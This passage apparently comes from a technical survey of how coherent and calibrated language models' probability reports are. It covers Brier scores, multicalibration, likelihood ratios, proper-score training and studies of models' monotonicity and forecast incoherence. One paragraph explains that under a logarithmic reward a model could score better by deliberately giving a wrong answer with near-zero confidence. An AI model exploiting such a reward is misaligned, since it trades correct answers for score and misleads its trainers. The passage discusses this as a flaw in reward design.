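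The other example tests *modus ponens*, the inference from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The bettor again gains at least $0.10 by selling tickets on the two premises and buying one on the conclusion. This assumes that "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. In ordinary speech people often mean something stronger, so a model may fail this test only because it interpreted the sentence as most speakers would.

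Passing level 3 likewise leaves inconsistencies among four or more probabilities untested. Suppose a system gives each of the four suits a probability of 0.30 for a card drawn from a standard deck. Any three of these figures are coherent, because they add up to 0.90 and leave 0.10 for the remaining suit. All four add up to 1.20, so a bettor who sells the system a ticket on every suit gains $0.20. The same can happen at any level k. If exactly one of k + 1 possibilities must be true and a system gives each of them a probability of 1/k, any k of the figures are coherent but the whole set is not.

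Higher levels take more computation to test. Among 1,000 claims there are about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four. For any fixed group size k, the work grows only polynomially with the number of claims, whereas testing full coherence is NP-complete.

This comparison assumes that the tester knows how the claims are related. "SETH" and "ETH" form a group of only two, but only a bettor who knows the theorem connecting them can safely bet against someone who gives them 0.60 and 0.50. The level measures how many claims a book combines, not how hard the entailment is to discover. A tester therefore has to decide which entailments a system should recognize, much as Gaifman's reasoner needs a stock of sentences.

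Repairs at a low level are worthwhile even if they leave other inconsistencies. Dragonevskiy proves that moving credences to the nearest point that passes a given level improves their total Brier score in every possible case. In the conjunction example, the nearest such credences are about 0.57, 0.57 and 0.13, and adopting them lowers the score by at least 0.003 whatever turns out to be true. This guaranteed improvement is a stronger reason to correct the inconsistencies one can find than any argument that depends on eventually removing them all.

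Dragonevskiy calls the level a system passes its degree of "understanding", which seems too strong a word even though he means only the system's grasp of inferences. A system would pass all five kinds of test in the table if it reported 0.5 for every claim, or if it were consistently certain that the Earth is flat.

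## What calibration requires, and what it leaves open

Coherence concerns only how a system's credences fit together, whereas calibration concerns how well its reported confidence matches the facts. Matta and colleagues note that calibration has become the main test of language models' confidence. But neither property guarantees the other, and a calibrated system can still violate monotonicity.

### How researchers measure calibration

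A system is calibrated on a set of claims if, for every probability p that it reports,

Pr(a claim is true | its report is p) = p,

where the claim is a random choice from the set. A system may rarely report exactly the same figure twice, so researchers sort reports into bins. Matta and colleagues use 20 bins, each 0.05 wide, and calculate the *root-mean-square calibration error*. For each bin, they square the difference between the fraction of claims that are true and the average report. They then average these squares, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the claims, and take the square root.

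Suppose a model reports 0.9 confidence in each of 100 claims, 80 of which are true, and 0.6 in each of another 100, 60 of which are true. Its confidence is 0.1 too high for the first group and matches the share of true claims in the second, so its root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.1², or about 0.07.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model can easily achieve a calibration error of zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If it answers 30 of 100 questions correctly and always reports a confidence of 0.3, all its reports fall in one bin and exactly match the frequency of correct answers there. Matta and colleagues use this example to argue that calibration is not enough, since a user can't tell from the reports which answers to trust.

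The Brier score penalizes such uninformative reports as well as miscalibration. If a fraction f of the claims reported at p are true, their average Brier score is

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The term (p − f)² measures miscalibration. The term f(1 − f) measures a lack of *discrimination*, which is the ability to separate true claims from false ones. The second term is 0 if the claims at that level are all true or all false, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half of them are true. The table gives the average of each term over 100 answers, 30 of them correct, for three sets of reports.

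| Reports | Miscalibration | Lack of discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 for 20 answers (18 correct), 0.15 for 80 (12 correct) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 for the same 20 answers, 0 for the other 80 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The overconfident reports in the bottom row have a better Brier score than the constant ones, although they are worse calibrated. Matta and colleagues measure discrimination separately with *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the constant reports and about 0.79 for the other two sets, which rank the answers in the same order.

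Judging people by calibration alone can give them a reason to hide what they know, as Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of rain is 0.9 on five days and 0.1 on another five, and regards the days as independent. If she reports these probabilities, she expects a squared calibration error of 0.018, because frequencies over five days vary by chance. If she reports 0.5 on all ten days, she expects only 0.009. Under the Brier score, she would expect 0.09 for reporting her real probabilities and 0.25 for reporting 0.5, so she has no reason to hide them.

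### Calibrated reports that violate monotonicity

Suppose that, for each of 100 patients, a model reports a confidence of 0.6 in "this patient has bacterial pneumonia" (A) and 0.5 in "this patient has pneumonia" (B). It also reports its confidence in 200 unrelated claims.

| Claims | Report | True |
|---|---|---|
| 100 claims of type A | 0.6 | 40 |
| 100 claims of type B | 0.5 | 60 |
| 100 unrelated claims | 0.6 | 80 |
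| 100 other unrelated claims | 0.5 | 40 |

For the claims about patients alone, the calibration error is about 0.16. With the unrelated claims included, 120 of the 200 claims at 0.6 are true, as are 100 of the 200 at 0.5, so the model is perfectly calibrated. It still violates monotonicity for all 100 patients. These violations affect its Brier score, which is 0.245 but would be 0.22 if the model reported the actual frequency for each row.

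van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, gives a similar example in which a forecaster says every day for 100 days that the probability is 0.3 for rain, 0.5 for rain or snow, and 0.3 for rain, snow or hail. If it never rains, and the other two claims are true on 50 and 60 days, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 claims at 0.3, exactly 60 are true.

Violations like these can arise even when someone bases every figure on sound statistics. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a man in Toronto reads in an almanac that about one day in five has precipitation, so he gives precipitation a probability of 1/5. To estimate the chance of snow, he looks outside, sees a cold, overcast December day, and says 1/3. Both figures may be accurate frequencies, but the first is for all days and the second is for days like this one.

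### Calibration within groups of pairs

Calibration rules out violations if it also holds within the right groups of claims. For given values a and b, the relevant group is all the pairs in which A entails B and the system reports confidence a in A and b in B. If the system is calibrated on the A claims in this group and, separately, on the B claims, then a fraction a of the A claims and a fraction b of the B claims are true. B is true whenever A is, so at least as many B claims as A claims are true, and therefore a ≤ b.

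If the reports in the group are off by at most ε for each type of claim, a can exceed b by at most 2ε. A large violation that recurs across many pairs is therefore a sign of miscalibration, even if the overall calibration error is zero.

Checking all the A claims as one group and all the B claims as another is not enough. The table shows 300 pairs that pass that test.

| Pairs | Report for A | A true | Report for B | B true |
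|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 40 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |

Of the A claims, 120 of the 200 at 0.6 are true, as are 20 of the 100 at 0.2. Of the B claims, 100 of the 200 at 0.5 are true, as are 90 of the 100 at 0.9. Each confidence level exactly matches the share of claims that are true, for both types, but the top row still contains 100 violations.

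Van Fraassen's final criterion avoids this problem by comparing only cases that received the same report on every question. Many such groups contain a single case, and reports on a single case can match the frequencies only if they are all 0 or 1. He therefore lets the group include imaginary cases. Reports are *potentially calibrated* if the frequencies in some imaginable series of cases with the same reports would match them as closely as one likes. He proves that reports have this property exactly when they obey the probability axioms. This gives a reason to accept monotonicity that doesn't depend on bets or a measure of accuracy, because if someone's reports violate it, no series of cases with the same reports could have frequencies that match them.

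Computer scientists have a related standard called *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within each of many groups that may overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) explains why language models need something like this. A model could be underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations to papers in functional analysis, and the two errors could cancel out in its overall calibration. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) points out that researchers could calibrate each group separately if the groups did not overlap. The task is harder when one question belongs to several groups, such as questions about medicine, questions about drug doses and questions in Spanish.

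Multicalibration across topics doesn't guarantee monotonicity, since all 300 pairs in the table could be about medicine. To guarantee it, the groups would have to depend on the model's own reports. One such group would be specific claims reported at 0.6 whose more general partner was reported at 0.5.

Groups can also be too narrow. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes that if every case has its own group, only the best possible predictor is multicalibrated. For questions with a settled answer, that predictor assigns probability 1 to every true claim and 0 to every false one, so meeting the standard would require omniscience about facts as well as logic.

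Matta and colleagues object that a system calibrated on a whole benchmark is miscalibrated on the questions it gets wrong. The objection seems weak, because nobody can identify those questions without knowing the answers. Miscalibration on medical questions is a more serious fault, because a developer can detect it and correct for it in advance.

### Coherent forecasters who are badly calibrated

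The statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and that it will not rain on any even-numbered day. This person is coherent. But if it rains on 30% of both kinds of day, rain falls on only 30% of the days when the person gave it probability 1, and also on 30% of the days when the person gave it probability 0.

Kadane was commenting on a theorem in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) about how coherent people must regard their own calibration. In the theorem, a forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, learns whether it rained, and then forecasts again. Someone selects a series of days by any rule that doesn't use a day's outcome to decide whether to include it, such as "all days with a forecast close to 0.3". Dawid proves that if the series is infinite, a coherent forecaster must be certain that the gap between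 the fraction of rainy days and the average forecast will shrink to zero.

This is because each forecast already takes account of everything the forecaster knows, so before each outcome he expects the difference between that outcome and his forecast to be zero on average. He must therefore believe that his errors cannot keep accumulating in one direction and that their average will shrink towards zero as the days go by.

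Dawid considered this result destructive for the theory of coherence. Suppose that every day a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and that for years the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. To stay coherent, he must regard this as a fluke and continue as before. Recalibrating his forecasts would be sensible, but Dawid argues that it would be incoherent, because the original forecasts were already supposed to reflect his past record. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, so it seems unreasonable to require them to assign zero probability to being miscalibrated.

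Kadane found the theorem less troubling. No finite record can contradict a prediction about an infinite series, and a fully coherent forecaster would have decided in advance how to respond to every possible record, which he thought nobody could do. His reply suggests that recalibration corrects for not having thought everything through. People and AI systems never think everything through, so if this is right, Dawid's result is a reason for them to check their calibration, whatever coherence implies for an ideal forecaster.

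Dawid had wondered whether any coherent forecaster could be immune to miscalibration. Oakes (1985) showed that none can, by giving a rule for the chance of rain that makes any given forecaster miscalibrated. When the forecast is 1/2 or less, the actual chance is the forecast plus 1/2, and when it is above 1/2, the actual chance is 1 minus the forecast. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 30% of the days with a forecast of 0.7. Seidenfeld concluded from Dawid's theorem that, since all coherent forecasters are certain of their own long-run calibration, including Kadane's dogmatist, that certainty is no reason to trust one of them over another.

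The theorem also assumes feedback, which a language model usually doesn't get while answering a set of test questions. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, explain that without feedback, a coherent person who regards a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if she also regards them as independent. Suppose 1,000 claims all depend on the same coin toss. She should give each a probability of 0.5, although she knows that either all or none of them will be true. Similarly, a coherent model could be poorly calibrated on a benchmark because many of the questions depend on one fact it was unsure about.

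### Calibration on mathematical claims

Calibration on mathematical claims does not require logical omniscience. Someone who cannot calculate distant digits of π can report a confidence of 0.1 that the nth digit is 7, for many values of n. *Digits of pi* (2025) notes that nobody has proved Émile Borel's 1909 suggestion that the ten digits occur equally often in the long run. But Peter Trueb calculated about 22.5 trillion digits in 2016, and each digit's frequency was within about 0.00000012 of 1/10. A person who reported 0.1 for every position would therefore have been almost perfectly calibrated on those digits.

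A logically omniscient reporter would also be calibrated, giving 1 to the true claims and 0 to the false ones. The two reporters differ in discrimination: the omniscient one has a Brier score of 0, and the one that gives 0.1 has a score of 0.09. The Brier score treats logical ignorance more fairly than the rate of incoherence, which counts the honest 0.1 as a serious fault.

Whether someone looks calibrated depends on which claims are grouped together. The 762nd to 767th decimals of π are all 9s. Someone who doesn't know this is right to give each of the six claims that these digits are 9 a probability of 0.1, but looks badly miscalibrated on those six claims. Adding more claims does not always help. *Logical Induction* describes clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where the sentences in each cluster are all true if a particular very distant digit of π is even and all false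 if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should give every sentence 0.5. But each cluster contains about 90% of all the sentences so far, so at the end of every cluster, either at least 90% or at most about 10% of the sentences so far are true.

Grouping claims can also make a poor reporter look well calibrated. Suppose a mathematician reports 0.8 for 100 conjectures, and only 70 are true. If she also reports 0.8 for 50 theorems that she knows are true, 120 of the 150 claims are true and she appears perfectly calibrated. *Logical Induction* therefore considers a stronger property, that no efficient rule can pick out sentences on which the reasoner's credences are consistently too high or too low. This resembles multicalibration with a separate group for every efficient rule. Logical inductors have this property only in the weak, long-run sense in which they are calibrated.

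Calibration is of little use for assessing confidence in a single famous conjecture. A computer scientist who gave the Exponential Time Hypothesis a credence of 0.90 before October 2026 was not miscalibrated merely because OpenAI's AI then refuted it. Judging her calibration would require looking at her credences in other conjectures, and the result would depend on whether these covered only complexity theory or number theory too.

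### Testing statements about support

Calibration concerns how probable claims are, so it cannot test a statement that evidence supports a claim. Learning that a playing card is black supports the claim that it is the ace of spades, because it raises the probability from 1/52 to 1/26, but the card is still probably something else. To test such a statement, one has to compare the probability of the claim with and without the evidence.

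Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A certain sign appears on the X-rays of 240 of those 300 and 160 of the other 700. The probability of pneumonia is 0.3 overall and 240/400, or 0.6, for patients with the sign. A model that reports 0.3 for every patient, before and after seeing the X-ray, is calibrated both times. But its reports imply that the sign is irrelevant, when it doubles the probability of pneumonia. To find this error, one has to check the reports separately for patients with the sign.

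The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In the X-ray example, it is (240/300) / (160/700), or 3.5. The odds of pneumonia before the X-ray were 3 to 7, and multiplying them by 3.5 gives odds of 3 to 2, a probability of 0.6. Evidence supports a claim exactly when the ratio is above 1. A black card gives a ratio of about 2 for "ace of spades" but exactly 1 for its consequence "ace", so a tester has to check each consequence of a claim separately.

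Forensic scientists use this ratio to test what experts say about evidence. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains that the ratio for a verdict is the share of same-source comparisons that received that verdict divided by the share of different-source comparisons that did. The result doesn't depend on how common same-source comparisons are in the test.

*Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) reanalyzes a study in which 57 examiners compared 20 pairs of photographs. The examiners reported "strong support" for the same person in 158 of 684 judgments on photographs of one person and in 4 of 456 on photographs of two people. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 26, but some forensic scales reserve "strong support" for ratios between 1,000 and 10,000. When Aggadi and colleagues apply a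 statistical model to all the examiners' responses to each pair, no pair gets a ratio above about 27. They conclude that examiners' language overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude. The gap may be smaller in casework, because the original researchers chose the photographs partly for their difficulty.

Experts and AI systems can also report likelihood ratios directly. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* describes a score for such reports. The penalty for reporting a ratio R is log₂(1 + 1/R) if the claim is true and log₂(1 + R) if it is false. The score is the average of the mean penalty for true claims and the mean penalty for false claims. Always reporting a ratio of 1, meaning the evidence is irrelevant, gives a score of exactly 1. The penalty for reporting 1,000 for a false claim is about 10.

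Another kind of test compares a model's updates with its own probabilities, so it needs no facts about the world. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) gave models text such as "My favourite author is" and measured the odds that the next words would be "Jane Austen" instead of "William Shakespeare". They then added the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" and measured the factor by which the odds changed. Under Bayes' theorem, this factor should equal the likelihood ratio, which they calculated from the probabilities the model gave the added sentence after each author's name. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the actual and expected changes ranged from about 0.48 to 0.74 for the models in their main table, and was generally higher for larger models.

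The correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates. A model that always moved in the right direction but only a tenth as far as it should would have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope, which was below 1 for every model. Even the largest, with about 15 billion parameters, moved only about half as far as its own probabilities required. The study covered only models without further training to follow instructions, so it is weak evidence about current AI assistants. The sentences were much less probable than the names, and Imran and colleagues suspect this is related to the small updates.

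*BASIL* (2025) applies a similar test to sycophancy. If a model's probability for a claim rises from 0.70 to 0.95 when the user expresses an opinion, the test compares this rise with the one Bayes' theorem gives from the model's own estimates of the evidence. This is more informative than checking whether the model changed its answer, since a user's opinion is sometimes good evidence. But a model can pass any test of this kind with a badly mistaken view of what the evidence shows, because the test checks only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

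### Training models with proper scores

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A model loses nothing by guessing under this reward, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) says that overconfidence is the expected result because the reward is not a proper score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) instead has the model state a confidence q with its answer and subtracts the Brier score from the reward, so a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and an incorrect one earns −q².

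If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². Because p² increases with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that answer's probability of being correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this result holds for a particular class of proper scores.

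*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that under the logarithmic score, a model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence near zero, because the penalty has no upper limit. For example, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.5 on average for correctness and loses about 0.69 for uncertainty, totalling −0.19. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0. Under the Brier score, the same two answers earn 0.25 and 0, so the model has no reason to give the wrong one.

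*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward differently. Users differ in how much confidence they need before they want an answer, and the method averages the reward over all such thresholds. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is correctness minus the Brier score. This also connects the Brier score to the betting argument. If someone offers a ticket on the answer at every price from 0 to 1, and the model buys every ticket priced below its stated confidence, its total profit is half this reward.

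Other methods change what the developer scores or how they score it. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score, as a penalty, to the probabilities of confidence tokens, and proves that this penalty is lowest when the model always picks the token closest to the true chance of being correct. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that when the training data include the right answers, a developer can apply the Brier score directly and avoid the random variation from sampling answers.

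These methods score each answer separately, so they penalize violations of monotonicity only indirectly. In the example with 100 patients, a proper score would reward the model for lowering its 0.6 for bacterial pneumonia and raising its 0.5 for pneumonia. But the model can learn to do this only if it can distinguish these claims from the unrelated ones to which it gave the same probabilities. If it cannot, 0.6 and 0.5 are already the best probabilities it can report for those two groups of claims, and training with the score would leave all 100 violations in place.

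## How far language models' confidence respects logical relations

Language models often give inconsistent probabilities to related claims. How often depends on the model, the claims and how the researcher asks. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models broke the rules of probability in much the same pattern as people, and that larger models deviated from them less. Those models are now obsolete, and later studies have examined newer ones and used harder tests.

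### Specific and general versions of a claim

The most direct test of monotonicity is to ask about a claim and then about more specific and more general versions of it. Freedman and Toni did this with up to 400 claims of uncertain truth, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ. GPT-4o wrote the variants, and the researchers checked each by hand. They asked seven models to state their confidence as a number and averaged five replies. On average, the models gave the specific version lower confidence than the original in 58% of pairs, and gave the general version higher confidence in 72%.

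Some of the remaining pairs are ties rather than violations, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures. They also tried a finer measure on GPT-4o, averaging the numbers it was most likely to output, weighted by their probabilities. With this measure, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 66% to 76% for specific versions and from 74% to 83% for general ones. Part of that gain may come from fewer ties. Ties can't explain the results for negation, where the probabilities of a claim and its negation added up to less than 0.85 or more than 1.15 in 64% of pairs. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o from August 2024, and most of the others were small open models.

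GPT-5, from August 2025, did better in a comparison with people. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reused a study in which Americans judged, shortly before the 2020 election, how likely Biden or Trump was to win various states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time told to play a person of the same age, sex, education and home state as one of the participants. "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri" entails "Biden wins Ohio", which entails "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri", so the top two rows of the table count violations of monotonicity.

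| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average gap between 1 and the total for a claim and its negation | 0.248 | 0.00004 |

The result for negation is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers and the six questions about single states came first. When it gave a figure for Trump in Ohio, it often already had its figure for Biden in Ohio and only had to subtract that from 100. By the later questions about combinations of states, many of the relevant answers were no longer available.

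GPT-5 might also have done well because it had information about the actual 2020 result. Imannezhad and colleagues checked this by asking about unnamed candidates in the 2028 election. The error rates fell further, to 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or", so that information doesn't explain the low rates. The researchers asked for intuitive first impressions, and a user who asked for a careful estimate might see fewer errors.

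### Two-step questions

A question such as "In which country was the director of this film born?" takes two steps. Matta and colleagues took 1,500 such questions from the MuSiQue dataset and compared confidence in each full question with confidence in its second step alone, after supplying the correct answer to the first. They reasoned that anyone who can answer the full question can also answer the second step, so confidence in the full question should never be higher.

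The main model tested was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from 2025. It answered each question 16 times at a temperature of 0.5, and its confidence in a question was the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The full question got the higher confidence in 31.0% of cases. Confidence in the full question should also equal the product of the confidence in each step, but it differed from this product by 0.257 on average.

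When Matta and colleagues asked the model to state a number instead, the violation rate was only 4.9%. But nearly all the stated numbers were close to 1, so one could rarely be much higher than another. The numbers also carried little information, with a calibration error of 0.778, against 0.251 for sampling, and an AUROC of 0.559, not much better than chance, against 0.825 for sampling. The token probabilities of "True" and "False" also bunched at the extremes. A low violation rate therefore counts in a method's favor only if its reports also vary with the difficulty of the question.

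The figure of 31.0% also has problems, because a model can answer the full question correctly even if it gets the first step wrong. For example, it might name the wrong director and still answer "the United States" because both directors were born there.

Supplying the first answer also changes the information. Suppose a model has nothing on who directed a film and gives 0.8 to the United States, because most directors in its training data were American. Told the director's name, which is equally common in Britain and Ireland, it gives 0.5 to each of those countries. Its highest confidence has dropped from 0.8 to 0.5, and a coherent reasoner could have done the same. (Matta and colleagues' appendix describes the easier question as the first step, not the second. If that is what they used, the entailment is weaker still.)

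Sampling frequencies may also differ from credences, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of choosing a token is proportional to the square of its original probability. This can reverse the order of two figures. Take questions with one-token answers:

| | Leading answer | Rivals | Leading answer's share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 0.50 | ten at 0.05 | 91% |
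| Easier question | 0.60 | one at 0.40 | 69% |

The original probabilities respect monotonicity and the sampled shares do not.

Sixteen samples are also few enough for chance to produce violations. If the leading answer to each question had a true frequency of 0.8, the full question would get higher confidence than the easier one about 41% of the time. With true frequencies of 0.8 for the full question and 0.9 for the easier one, this would still happen about 14% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that the violations are not sampling noise, because drawing more samples made the model's confidence differ more between paraphrases of a question. But that check tested paraphrases, so it provides little evidence about entailment.

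Smaller tests on other models from 2024 and 2025 found violation rates from 14% for Llama 3.2 3B to 40% for Llama 3 8B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 24%. The standard errors imply that only about 14 to 40 usable questions remained per model, too few to rank the models. The results seem to show that sampled confidence often violates monotonicity on such questions, but not that 31.0% of the model's credences do.

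### Forecasts as betting prices

Forecasting questions avoid some of these difficulties, because a researcher can write claims whose logical relations are exact. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten checks on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. One check, called "Consequence", tests monotonicity. Others cover negation, paraphrase, "and", "or" and conditional probability. The models answered each question separately.

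The score for each check is the profit that a bettor could guarantee against a market maker who sets prices by a logarithmic rule. If a model gives one claim a probability of 0.60 and gives 0.50 to a second claim that the first entails, the pair scores about 0.0102, just above the 0.01 cutoff for failure. The logarithm makes the score stricter near 0 and 1. A claim at 0.50 with its negation at 0.60 also scores about 0.010, while a claim at 0.89 with its negation at 0.01 scores about 0.057, though both totals miss 1 by 0.10. This strictness seems right for rare dangers, where the difference between 1% and 11% can matter a lot.

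Paleka and colleagues found that forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores. For some consistency checks, such as conditional probability, the correlation was above 0.9, but other checks gave little indication of forecasting accuracy. This relationship is useful because researchers can measure consistency immediately, whereas they can't compute a Brier score until the outcome is known.

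Separate checks can each find nothing wrong with a set of forecasts that is incoherent as a whole. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore test all the forecasts in a set together. Suppose a model gives probability pᵢ to event i, and a bettor stakes bᵢ on it, with a negative stake for a bet against. If outcome j occurs, the bettor's profit is

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ),

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The measure is the highest profit that the bettor can guarantee in every outcome when the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. Finding it is a *linear program*, a problem in which the goal and all the limits are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Computers solve such problems quickly when the list of outcomes is short. Like the guaranteed loss per ticket in the pneumonia example, the answer equals the size of the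 smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, a model forecast a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave these probabilities:

| Return | Probability | Bettor's position |
|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| From −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a ticket |

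The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the wide range's probability. The bettor gains a third of that difference, about 0.011, whatever the stock does. A test of monotonicity alone would have missed the error, since each narrow range has a lower probability than the wide one.

### What the stock forecasts showed

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 pairs of a stock and a date from August to December 2025. Each model was given the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. Four ranges of return can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the model gave a probability for each event in a separate session. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as well as older open models.

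Incoherence varied about a hundredfold across models. The average guaranteed profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On an average stock-day, making Mistral's 14 figures coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 0.20. Rounding to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005. Each model ran with its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking might change if all the models were allowed the same amount of reasoning.

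Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings of models by accuracy and by coherence still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the newer models may have been trained on data from the test period, which would distort their accuracy but leave the measure of incoherence valid. The correlation is across models, so it does not mean that making a given model more coherent would improve its accuracy to the same degree.

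Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models. They asked about two stocks on the same day, then added 16 questions about combinations, such as one stock falling sharply while the other rises. The extra questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than doubling it. Adding events can never lower this measure, because the bettor can ignore them, so they also compared sets of equal size that differed in whether the combinations added up to one of the other events. The sets where they did were more incoherent by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days, partly because every extra equation is one more that separate answers can break.

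The method also works for outcomes that won't be known for years. The guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008 for one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead.

### How the question is asked

The same model can be nearly coherent or clearly incoherent depending on the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar varied one thing at a time:

| Change to the prompt or procedure | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
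| Add how often recent returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to start from those frequencies and then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two events together, neither of which entails the other | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
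| Average up to five answers | Slightly lower |

A headline makes the forecasts less coherent, which is a little alarming because users would want a forecaster to take relevant news into account. Averaging GPT-OSS-120B's five answers to each question helped little because all five were the same for 95% of the questions, so most of its incoherence was not random.

The researchers also tested the effect of adding a short, irrelevant note from the person requesting the forecast, such as that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The note "my gut says the probability is around 70%" was among the worst. A note like this could cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards 70%. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 0.40 and its complement 0.60. If the note moves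 each figure a fifth of the way towards 0.70, they become 0.46 and 0.62, which add up to 1.08.

Asking about all the events together removed nearly all the incoherence, but users rarely do this. They ask one question, and perhaps a related one in a later conversation. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes incoherence as the norm for forecasting systems that receive each question separately.

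Asking models to think step by step has had mixed results. Matta and colleagues found that it reduced Llama 3 8B's average error in the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144 but barely reduced the model's sensitivity to paraphrase. In Freedman and Toni's tests, it left the average success rates almost unchanged, at 58% for specific versions and 73% for general ones.

### The newest models tested

The most recent models in any of these studies are those of Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The study tests the *law of total probability*. If exactly one of several possibilities z must be true, then for any claim X

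Pr(X) = Σ Pr(z) × Pr(X | z).

Monotonicity follows from this law, by much the same steps as in its proof from the axioms.

In one item, the model must estimate the probability that a textile plant will close, given conflicting reports from three sources. One source is a newspaper that may be careful or careless, and its track record is evidence of which. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The probability of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these figures in a separate call and compared the model's direct answer for closure with the answer implied by its other figures.

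The table gives the gap between the two in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. To calculate the persistent gap, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and removed the part that came from rewording.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
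| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

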